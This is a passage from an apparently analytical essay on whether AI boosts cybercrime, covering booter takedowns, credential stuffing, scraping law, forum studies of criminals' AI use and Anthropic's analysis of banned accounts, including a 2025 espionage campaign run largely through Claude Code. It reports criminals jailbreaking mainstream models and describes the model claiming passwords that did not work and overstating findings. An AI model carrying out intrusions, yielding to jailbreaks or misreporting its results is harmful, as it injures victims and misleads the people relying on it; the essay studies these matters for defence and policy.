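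This is good evidence for a single campaign, because the United States serves as a comparison and players in both countries use many of the same services. The vDOS sentencing came just before the adverts, but its effect lasted only three weeks. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

The adverts were unlikely to deter established customers, so Collier and colleagues infer that newcomers had been driving the growth in British attacks. The falls in attacks after takedowns suggest that customers lacked the skill to flood a target on their own, since otherwise closing the services would have made little difference.

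### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began the largest operation against booters up to that time. They seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then running. On 5 May 2023 they seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first wave. The National Crime Agency had also set up decoy booters. Anyone who registered on one later saw a warning, and police visited some of them.

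Vu and colleagues could follow this through several sources because some of them had helped the police by testing and ranking booters every week. They applied the same kind of model as in 2019 to each of their four sources, splitting NETSCOUT's attacks into UDP attacks (reflected and similar floods) and TCP attacks, which booters use less.

| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after it | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
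|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The last column converts the model's estimates into percentages. The fall was concentrated in the type of attack that booters sell most, which makes the takedown a likely cause. The fall ended within about six weeks, and in some counts attacks then rose above their old level. Attacks also fell in two of the four sources over Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the team treats its figures as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

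Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, usually under a nearly identical name, and half of those were back within 19 hours. All 11 from the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The median time operators took to go from registering a new domain to running a working site fell from eight hours to two.

Visits to the reopened sites were 80 to 90% below the old level. The decoys drew only 7,001 visits in two months and had almost no visitors after about a week, but they made people on forums warier of any new booter. Forum members had also mostly stopped claiming that booters were legal, a common claim five years earlier.

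Yet attacks recovered while visits to the seized booters stayed low. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves without growing much, and the recovery came from many small new services. The campaign did persuade some operators to leave. Of the 23 who gave up, one advertised for freelance programming work. But new sellers replaced them as long as customers were still looking for a booter.

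### Police action since 2024

Police have continued to act against booters under the name Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters and arrested three administrators in France and Germany, and the National Crime Agency started a new round of Google adverts. The University of Salamanca's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation* reports that Polish police arrested four more administrators in May 2025 and that police seized nine domains.

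The action of 13 April 2026 targeted customers on a much larger scale. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) reports that 21 countries took part, sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, took down 53 domains and made four arrests. Police had details of some three million accounts. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), they then ran search adverts aimed at young people and had more than 100 links to booters removed from search results.

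In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser. It had already taken one of the site's domains in 2022, in the largest operation of its time, but the service carried on for almost four more years. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users and prices from €25 to €19,999. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, puts the number of attacks in the hundreds of thousands.

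Booter customers include adults as well as teenagers. *A Norwegian Fine After 1,000 Online Attacks* (Teige, 2026) reports that a man in his thirties accepted a fine of about €1,870 in December, after police linked him to more than 1,000 attacks. The fine covered only the offences recent enough to prosecute.

Police announcements give the number of domains, arrests and warnings, which can't show whether attacks fell. Measurements up to 2023 indicate that disruption made operators lose time and customers and drove about half of the first-wave booters out of business, but didn't reduce the number of attacks for more than a few months at a time.

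### Why police could disrupt it at all

Booters have to advertise publicly to find customers, so the police can find them too. The longest fall in attacks in the 2019 study followed the closure of a forum section, and after the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests in 2024, booters almost disappeared from its results. Operators also depend on ordinary companies. Of the 49 domains in the first wave, 40 came from one American registrar, Namecheap. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, although vDOS probably stayed profitable.

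The trade is also concentrated. Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers handled 97% of the resale traffic they could see on the seized sites, and few people are able and willing to manage the servers. Commercial AI services are visible and take payments too, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need a shop or a supplier.

The last feature was that many customers thought they were doing something harmless and legal, so a warning could change their minds. Warnings may not work as well on more committed criminals. For comparison, Collier and colleagues cite research on online drug markets, which found that sales seemed to rise after well-publicised prison sentences.

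## Bots that test stolen passwords and copy websites

Credential stuffing is the automated testing of stolen passwords on other sites. It works because many people reuse passwords. An attacker can get the stolen passwords from one seller and the program that tries them from another, whereas a booter's customer bought the whole attack from one website.

Scraping bots, which copy information from websites in bulk, use much of the same equipment, but their owners often break no law.

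### How credential stuffing works

The attacker starts with a list of usernames and passwords from earlier breaches. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2022) cites an estimate by New York's Attorney General that more than 15 billion stolen credentials were circulating, though many must be duplicates or out of date.

The attacker then uses a program that can log in to many different sites. It needs a configuration file for each site, which describes the login page and how to tell a successful login from a failed one. People with some skill write these files and others buy or copy them, so a beginner can attack a well-known site without writing anything.

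A site would notice thousands of failed logins from a single internet address, so attackers rent access to many addresses and spread the attempts among them. Each attempt then looks like a customer mistyping a password. Most attempts fail, as *New York Attorney General Announces 1.1 Million Accounts Compromised in Credential Stuffing* (Hunton) notes, but each costs almost nothing. Attackers then empty or sell the accounts they get into. *Stolen Uber user logins are for sale on the dark web* (Hackett, 2015) reported a price of $1 each.

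In November 2022, a group of young Americans used stolen passwords to break into about 60,000 accounts on a fantasy sports and betting site, according to the Justice Department's *Third Defendant Sentenced To Prison For Hacking Fantasy Sports And Betting Website*. The department's *U.S. v. Garrison* identifies the site as DraftKings. In some of the accounts, the group could add their own payment method and withdraw the whole balance. They took about $600,000 from about 1,600 accounts, an average of about $375 each.

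So they robbed fewer than 3% of the accounts they had broken into. Access to others was sold in online shops for stolen accounts, and one member of the group, Nathan Austad, ran such a shop. Kamerin Stokes bought accounts in bulk for his own shop, with listed balances totaling more than $125,000. He reopened the shop after pleading guilty, saying that he had lawyers to pay, according to the Justice Department's *Defendant Sentenced To Prison For Hacking Betting Website*. He received 30 months in prison, while Austad and Joseph Garrison, who had launched the attack, received 18 months each.

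Garrison was 18 when prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department's *Wisconsin Man Charged With Hacking Fantasy Sports And Betting Website* reports that a search of his computer found about 700 configuration files for dozens of corporate websites and nearly 40 million username and password pairs. If the group had tried all 40 million pairs on DraftKings, about one in 670 would have worked, but prosecutors have not said which list it used.

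The same New York investigation found more than 1.1 million compromised accounts at 17 companies, according to the announcement reproduced in *New York Attorney General James Alerts 17 Companies to "Credential Stuffing" Cyberattacks* (Dissent, 2022). Investigators found the accounts by reading forums where attackers share working logins, so they would have missed any that attackers did not share.

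### The Uber breach and the limits of labour

Sanabria uses the 2016 breach of Uber to argue that there are too few attackers for all the easy targets. In his account, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tried leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and picked out the logins that opened private projects. More than 100,000 worked. The pair listed the organisations these logins led to and sorted them by website popularity, which put Uber at the top. Sanabria says they had time to use only one other set of logins before their arrest, which left 99.997% untouched.

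The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, reports that the intruders said they got in with passwords exposed in other breaches. Uber had not banned its engineers from reusing passwords or required a second login step on GitHub. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that the GitHub passwords of 12 Uber employees had been obtained through credential stuffing. In the code stored on GitHub, the intruders found a key to Uber's data on Amazon's cloud service. They downloaded 25.6 million names and email addresses and the driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people, and Uber paid them $100,000.

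One of the pair, Vasile Mereacre, testified that they had copied the method from attacks they read about on online forums and had no particular company in mind at first, according to Courthouse News.

The figure of 100,000 working logins rests on Sanabria's account. Neither the Justice Department's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* nor the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), an appeal judgment about the Uber security chief who covered up the breach, gives a count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Plead Guilty to Uber and Lynda.com Hacks* mentions a custom-built tool for checking GitHub accounts, which fits the story of a hired script. But the 99.997% figure can't be exact, because it would mean the pair used only three of the 100,000 logins, and they had passwords for 12 people at Uber alone.

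An arrest doesn't seem to be what stopped them either. Uber identified the two men in January 2017 and sent someone to meet each of them. The conspiracy they admitted to ended that month, almost three years before they pleaded guilty. They may have left the other logins alone because they were afraid, or because most of the accounts belonged to people with nothing worth stealing.

Still, the plea agreements show that each victim took a lot of work. The pair passed Uber's cloud login to a "technically proficient hacker", who found the files that held 57 million user records. They then negotiated for another three weeks before Uber paid. Next they tried to extort LinkedIn with data on 90,000 accounts at its training site, Lynda.com, but LinkedIn refused to pay and tried to identify them.

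This is reasonable evidence that labour limited what these two attackers could do, though not that it was the only limit. Searching stored code for keys was already easy to automate in 2016, because the keys follow a recognisable pattern. Deciding which files mattered and persuading a company to pay were harder. An AI agent could sort the files and write the emails, so the pair could have approached many more companies, but it couldn't have made LinkedIn pay. This use of AI would add harm through an old method, as the method claim predicts.

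### What scrapers do, and when they do harm

A scraper requests web pages much as a browser does, picks out the parts its owner wants, such as names or prices, and saves them in a table. It then follows links to other pages and does the same there. Search engines depend on such programs, as does the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. Cambridge researchers used a scraper to build CrimeBB, their collection of posts from criminal forums. Companies also scrape their competitors. Gizmodo's *Uber's Massive Scraping Program Collected Data* describes a team at Uber that gathered information about rivals online.

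The harm from scraping depends on what people collect and how they use it. A file that links millions of phone numbers to names gives fraudsters a list of people to target, while a single stranger's number is of little use to them. The same file can help a stalker find someone who has moved or changed their name. Scrapers can also slow a site down or raise its running costs, even when the information they copy is harmless.

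The largest well-documented case involved Facebook. Its contact tool let people upload the phone numbers in their address books to find friends who had accounts. In 2018 and 2019, scrapers uploaded numbers in bulk and recorded the profile that matched each one. In April 2021, someone posted the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million people on a hacking forum for free. Facebook replied that nobody had hacked its systems, which was true in the sense that the scrapers had used a feature the company provided.

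Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook's owner Meta in the European Union, still held the company responsible and in November 2022 fined it €265 million for failing to build data protection into the design of its contact tools. Facebook had changed the tool by then, but the phone numbers had already been published, and they remain useful to fraudsters for as long as their owners keep them.

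Credential stuffing and scraping can also work together. In 2023 an attacker broke into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, a genetic testing company, using reused passwords. Many customers had agreed to share details with people who appeared to be their relatives, so the attacker could copy information about nearly seven million people. That is roughly 490 people for every account broken into, so a count of stolen logins would badly understate the harm. The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million in June 2025, partly because the company had not required a second login step.

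### Where the law draws the line

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids using a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. Neither prohibition neatly fits the scraping of public web pages, since they are open to everyone.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. A person breaks this law by entering a part of a computer that is closed to them, but not by misusing information from a part that is open to them.

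The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. The court sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The judges thought the hacking law probably did not cover pages that anyone can open without a password.

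hiQ lost in the end anyway. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month it accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it. Contracts have limits too. In January 2024 the same judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a company that sells scraping tools and access to other people's internet connections, from scraping public pages while logged out.

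Credential stuffing is a much easier legal case, because the attacker uses someone else's password to get past an access restriction. Uber tried to treat its intruders as researchers after the fact and had them sign an agreement saying so. The Ninth Circuit held that this permission came too late to make their access lawful.

Data protection law matters more outside the United States, because it covers personal information even when that information is public. In August 2023, 12 data protection authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, published a joint statement on scraping. They said social media companies must protect public profiles too, and that bulk scraping of profiles can count as a reportable data breach in many countries. They recommended limiting how many profiles one account can view per hour or day, and watching for new accounts that look up unusually many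 people.

Sixteen authorities signed a follow-up in October 2024, after discussions with several of the companies. They noted that scrapers could use AI to avoid detection and that companies could use AI to catch them. The statements are not legally binding, so each authority still has to enforce its national law. The best-known penalties have fallen on the sites that held the data, probably because it is easier to fine a known company than to find an anonymous scraper.

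### How well defences against bots work

Rate limits slow down or block an address that makes too many requests. They stop careless scrapers and the simplest login bots, but an attacker who rents thousands of addresses can keep each one below the limit. A site can also limit attempts per account, but credential stuffing may try each account only once.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights, no longer work well against bots. A team led from the University of California, Irvine, tested several kinds in 2023. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got between 50% and 84% right, while published programs took less than a second and were almost always correct. New York's Attorney General had already judged CAPTCHAs less effective than software that looks for signs of automation, according to *Credential Stuffing*, the law firm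 Kelley Drye's summary of the office's advice to businesses.

Such detection software can block many login attempts. HUMAN Security, which sells it, quotes the same official guide on a restaurant chain whose supplier blocked more than 271 million attempts in 17 months, or about half a million a day. That figure shows the scale of the attacks, but not how many attempts got through.

A second login step, such as a code on the user's phone, removes most of the value of a stolen password. In 2019, Google and two American universities studied attacks on Google accounts and found that a code sent by text message had stopped all the automated attacks they saw, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. But New York's investigators found that attackers had got into more than 140,000 accounts at one business because its second step was set up wrongly. GitHub began requiring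 a second step from people who contribute code in 2023, seven years after the Uber breach.

Sites and browsers can also compare passwords with lists of leaked ones. Google tried this in 2019 with a browser extension that checked 21 million logins by nearly 670,000 people. About 1.5% of the logins used a leaked username and password, but users changed the password after only 26% of the warnings. Refusing a leaked password when the user first chooses it gets better results than warnings do, and American government standards have required federal agencies to do this since 2017.

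The most effective measures therefore remove the weakness and don't depend on recognising the bot, so they are less affected if AI improves the bots. But a second login step annoys customers and locks some out, and companies that fear losing sales often leave it optional.

### Who writes the bots now

A coding assistant can easily write a login bot. Companies use harmless versions to test their own login pages, so a model provider often can't tell from one request whether the user is an attacker. Scrapers have even more legitimate uses.

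The best evidence on criminals themselves comes from researchers at Edinburgh, Strathclyde and Cambridge, who studied posts on underground forums. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that AI helped already skilled people far more than beginners, most of whom lacked the knowledge to use it well. AI worked best in areas that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots for harassment and fraud. It also helped them disguise the patterns that security systems look for. The University of Edinburgh described this as evolution rather than revolution. It credited the major chatbots' safeguards with reducing harm, though some forum members had begun to get round them.

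These findings support the method claim and count against the people claim. They also fit what was on Garrison's computer, since someone who already has 700 configuration files gains little from an assistant that can write another. AI should help more with sites too small for anyone to have written a file, and with scrapers, which tend to stop working when a site changes its layout. A language model can read the new page and keep going, so the owner doesn't have to repair the scraper.

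Some beginners get further with AI. In February 2025, police in Tokyo arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over a program that tried stolen passwords on Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT to help write it, and had opened phone lines in customers' names and sold them. It isn't clear how much AI added to the harm, because ready-made programs for testing stolen passwords had been available for years. Police cases also can't show how common such attackers are.

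Specialists who deal with online abuse think AI plays a larger role. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 specialists from fields including scams and harassment. The participants thought AI had greatly increased the scale and speed of attacks and made it easier for newcomers to create harmful content. They expected attackers to stay ahead at first and defenders to catch up later. These views don't necessarily conflict with the forum study, since making a fake picture takes much less skill than running a network of bots. But they are opinions about abuse in general, and most of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI models.

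### Bots that look like people

Sites look for signs that a visitor is a program, such as requests at perfectly regular intervals. Bot operators respond by running real browsers and making their timing less regular. They have also moved from data centres, whose addresses are easy to recognise, to home connections. Companies such as Bright Data openly sell access to home connections for purposes such as comparing prices in different countries.

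Other sellers use infected computers. In May 2024, American authorities announced the arrest of the alleged operator of 911 S5, a service that sent customers' traffic through home computers without the owners' knowledge. It had used more than 19 million internet addresses, and prosecutors said the operator had earned $99 million.

Phone farms are racks of real phones that one person controls from a computer. To an app, each phone looks like an ordinary customer's. In December 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into Doublespeed, a start-up that used about 1,100 phones to run AI-generated accounts promoting products on TikTok. Related businesses rent out phone numbers, which fraudsters need because many sites text a code to new users before opening an account. In October 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the closure of one such business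 in Latvia with 40,000 active SIM cards. Customers had used its numbers to create more than 49 million accounts.

AI can write the posts for such accounts and some of the software that controls them, but it doesn't supply phones, SIM cards or home internet connections. As with the servers behind booters, somebody has to buy and maintain the equipment, and police can seize it.

Measurements of bot traffic are much less reliable than headlines suggest. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, reported that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024, and classed 37% of all traffic as "bad bots". Those shares come from its customers' sites, and the company benefits from a high figure. They also don't measure crime, since a scraper that ignores the site owner's wishes may be legal.

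The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and doesn't sell bot protection, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that Wikimedia has to fetch from its main data centres. Here AI added to the load on websites by creating demand for their contents, regardless of who wrote the scrapers.

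Counts of bot traffic can be wrong because some bots pass as people. In May and June 2025, Wikimedia recorded unusually heavy traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to be human. After improving its detection methods, it concluded that much of this traffic had come from bots built to avoid being noticed.

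## What criminals use AI for: forum posts and banned accounts

Researchers can get a wider view than police cases give by reading criminals' forum posts or examining what banned users typed into AI systems. Both point mostly to old kinds of attack, but they give different impressions of how much AI helps people with little skill.

### How the forum study worked

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of forums and the source of the earlier findings on bots. It starts with two possible futures. In the more dramatic one, the "stand-alone complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, criminals buy a set of AI agents that does the work of a whole gang and leave it running for income. In the more modest one, "vibercrime", coding assistants save criminals time and let in some newcomers, but the trade stays organised much as it is.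 The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI and using the code it produces with little checking.

The team searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge collection of forum posts, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. That left 97,895 threads, too many to read.

The researchers took 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the topics that a statistical model had found in the collection. A language model running on their own computers picked out 2,603 more that seemed to be about coding with AI. Two of the researchers read these 3,203 threads, and one then read more than 20,000 other discussions.

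The language model also labeled each thread, and it put 1.9% of them under "using vibe coding". That figure, which press reports have quoted, is unreliable. When the researchers read the threads, they found that the model had almost always chosen the wrong label, so they dropped the percentages from their analysis. The model was still useful for finding threads to read, since about 80% of those it picked out concerned AI.

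The 1.9% figure would mean little even if the labels were right. The search words included "model", which must have brought in many threads that had nothing to do with AI. The labels also covered only coding, and other uses of AI were far more common in the threads sampled at random and by topic.

### What forum members got out of AI

In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised chatbots for criminals, such as WormGPT, that they said had no safeguards. Forum members discussed these products often, but mostly to ask for free access or to speculate about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that a beginner had learned to hack or built a working tool with one. People who said they had developed one of these chatbots later wrote that it was only an unrestricted version of ordinary AI, and that anyone could get the same results from a free model.

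By late 2024, forum members' interest had moved to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. Members complained that a jailbreak now rarely worked for more than a week. Open-weight models don't have this problem because nobody else can update a copy that a user has downloaded, but members found them slower and less capable.

Forum members who could already program did benefit from AI. One had spent an hour trying ten ready-made scripts for sorting his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Most of the success stories, like his, concerned day jobs and hobbies. In criminal projects, AI mainly replaced web searches and cheat sheets, and people who used it to write code spent some of the time they saved checking that code. Several members warned that someone who can't program won't know which part of the code has broken, or even how to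 ask the AI to fix it.

Beginners had less to gain from AI because forums were already full of tested attack scripts, often with instructions and a seller who answered questions. When one member posted an AI-written method for disguising malware, another replied that criminals who worked like this would make a security analyst's job easy. Many newcomers also join a forum for the company and would rather learn from other members than from a chatbot.

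This fits the work-averse attacker that Allodi and colleagues described, who has no reason to write a new exploit while an old one still makes money. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. They also looked for services that use AI to run the servers behind booters, manage botnets or turn stolen access into cash. Booter operators tire of this work, so there should be demand for such services, but they found nobody advertising one.

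### Spam, bots and fraud

AI made more difference in businesses that had always depended on volume. Some forum members make money by filling websites with cheap articles, pushing them up Google's search results and selling ads on them. From 2024 they complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, and Google was showing AI summaries above the results. Many responded by using AI to produce more pages. One explained how to copy a directory of doctors and have a language model turn each entry into sentences, creating hundreds of pages that Google is less likely to penalise for thin content.

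These schemes still take a lot of human work and earn little. A typical one involved generating and selling e-books, which brought in perhaps a few hundred dollars a week.

AI also helped people who run social media bots, who were already skilled at making their accounts look less alike.

In romance fraud, the fraudster pretends to be an attractive stranger and asks for money. Forum members used AI to talk to more victims at once and to make photos for them. One said he answered messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, made live video calls with a false face. Others said the fraud was getting harder because potential victims had grown suspicious or turned to chatbots for romance. Some concluded that real human conversation was now worth more.

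In the harm formula, AI raises the number of targets per fraudster, but the success rate and the loss per victim fall as more people do the same thing. This evidence supports the method claim for crime in general, since spam and romance scams are much older than chatbots. It shows less about hacking, because little of this activity involves breaking into computers.

### What changed in 2026

Coding assistants improved quickly around the end of 2025, so the researchers took a second sample that ran to 10 July 2026. This brought the total to 175,290 threads, and they read 575 of them.

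Forum members began using AI to code on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers, and mainly used Anthropic's Claude. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Many beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and members who had built whole projects with AI found them hard to maintain.

Forum members also often complained about money. Some said they had finished a program with AI's help but couldn't sell it. Freelance programmers said that work was getting scarce and prices were falling. A coding assistant gives a criminal little advantage over competitors who have the same one. Some sellers did start selling the AI tools themselves, including fake access to paid Claude accounts.

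Members also discussed AI agents, mostly for maintenance and running bots. They talked much more than before about phone farms and home internet connections, which AI can't supply.

### What silence on a forum means

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. They couldn't see invitation-only groups, organised gangs or government hackers, and some criminals have moved from forums to services such as Telegram and Discord. Someone who finds a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it.

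The researchers reply that a useful method would leave traces, because AI was a popular enough subject that anyone who had one could benefit from selling it or earn respect by showing it off. This is a good argument about tools for beginners, which are worth most to a seller with many customers, but it is weaker for a skilled attacker who earns more by using a method than by selling it.

A lack of forum posts about a use of AI doesn't always mean that it failed. The researchers found that posts about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, and they think people stopped posting because the methods had begun to work and no longer needed discussion. Hacking had no early burst of success stories, so failure is the more likely explanation for the lack of posts about it.

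People's accounts of their own work can also be misleading. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them 19% slower. If criminals misjudge AI in the same way, skilled forum members may be overestimating the time they save.

A smaller study points in the same direction. It covered 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. The forums included XSS and Exploit, where more professional criminals trade. Hughes and colleagues describe what seems to be the same study, and say it found many attempts to adapt mainstream AI and very little success with chatbots made for criminals.

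The University of Edinburgh reported that the team's message to industry was "don't panic yet". The team saw a more immediate danger in companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which even unskilled criminals could attack. AI would then add to misuse by giving criminals new weak targets, whether or not they used AI themselves.

### What banned accounts asked for

An AI company can see what its users ask for, including users who would never post on a forum. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the paper includes only those whose activity the researchers could see in enough detail.

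They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. This produced 13,873 observations. The typical account had used AI for 16 different techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a breached computer | 55.9% |
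| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine in a breached network | 6.5% |

Most of the accounts used AI to prepare tools. Few used it to make decisions inside someone else's network, even though 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself. Use shifted slightly towards live attacks between the first and second half of the year. Requests for help finding user accounts in a breached network rose 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell 8.6%.

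The American telecoms company Verizon included an earlier version of the data in its annual report on data breaches. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, TechTarget reported. A technique counted as uncommon if at most one known malware program already used it, and the median technique had 55, according to a summary on the personal site jcmunera.pages.dev. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Verizon described AI's effect as "operational", meaning that AI automates familiar techniques and lets attackers use them on a larger scale.

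This is direct evidence for the method claim, but a little weaker than it looks. ATT&CK lists methods that researchers have already seen, so almost anything they sort into it will seem familiar. An ordinary category such as "malware development" could include a program unlike any before it. The figures also count requests rather than damage.

### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams more often multiply such factors, as the harm formula does, because an attack with no victim does no harm.

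In an invented example, an account scores 0.9 for threat, 0.6 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying the scores gives zero, while adding them with equal weights gives 1.5 out of 3, or 50 on a scale of 100. Adding suits Anthropic's purpose, because it wants its staff to notice someone who has just built working malware but hasn't used it yet.

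The same choice makes the score a poor measure of uplift, because a user can earn points for malicious intent or for harm that never happened. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Nearly all of that rise was from low to medium, because fewer than 1% of accounts in the data Verizon used were rated high or critical. Users may have become more dangerous as models improved. Anthropic may also have got better at noticing dangerous users, which Guru and colleagues accept as part of the explanation. The trend can't distinguish these causes because it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught.

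In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the threat part of the score included the user's technical skill, so the company took skill out and compared it with what remained. The correlation was weak (r = 0.28), with differences in skill accounting for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The least skilled users had used AI for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20. The company concludes that AI can now carry out advanced steps for people who could not have managed them before.

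One might expect a stronger connection with skill if beginners gained nothing from AI, but the way accounts entered the study probably also weakens it. A beginner who made a few clumsy requests, got nowhere and gave up was unlikely to leave enough detail for Anthropic to analyse. The beginners who remain are therefore more persistent and successful, which makes skill look less important than it is.

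The number of techniques is also a poor guide to what beginners can do, because it counts the techniques they asked for, whether or not they worked. It would help more to know how many of the 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks belonged to unskilled people, and whether those people got what they wanted.

Anthropic sells the model that these users abused, so it benefits if customers believe that it catches criminals. Reports of dangerous users also make its models look powerful. Outsiders can't check the scores against the conversations, but the company has little reason to invent such unflattering figures.

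### The espionage campaign of 2025

One account holder in the study, a group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company's staff noticed the group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The staff confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

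The group had written a program that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. A human operator chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit one and tested it. In one example this took Claude one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude tried stolen passwords on other systems, searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. People approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision on which data to take.

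Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. At peak times it sent several requests a second, which no person could do.

The methods were ordinary. The group relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers use, such as scanners and password crackers, and its own code connected them to the model. It used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. Claude found weaknesses that the human operators had not pointed out, but the one described in the report is of a well-known type, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on his behalf.

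Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt" and that Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for not publishing the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, a security company founder, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than everyone else does. These are reasons to be careful with Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The estimate also doesn't measure how many break-ins the group would have managed without AI.

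The campaign supports the method claim and counts against the people claim, because the attackers were well organised and well resourced. AI gave them more labour, so a group that could already break into companies could now attack many at once with a few people supervising.

Anthropic warned at the time that less experienced groups might soon do the same. Ten months later, it reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigates, helped by free programs that provide much the same structure. These attackers include state spies, extortion gangs and a lone French-speaking activist who took about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

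That is the strongest statement of the people claim from anyone with access to the evidence. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical. Some of the attackers also had more training than a quick description suggests. One Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company. That group also used Claude to look for unknown flaws, so a few of these cases go beyond the method claim.

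### Attackers' own logs

Coding assistants often save conversations on the user's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of conversation records that attackers had left behind. The researchers could often see the attackers' instructions alongside the resulting programs, and sometimes the stolen data, which let them judge what an attacker knew and whether the attack worked.

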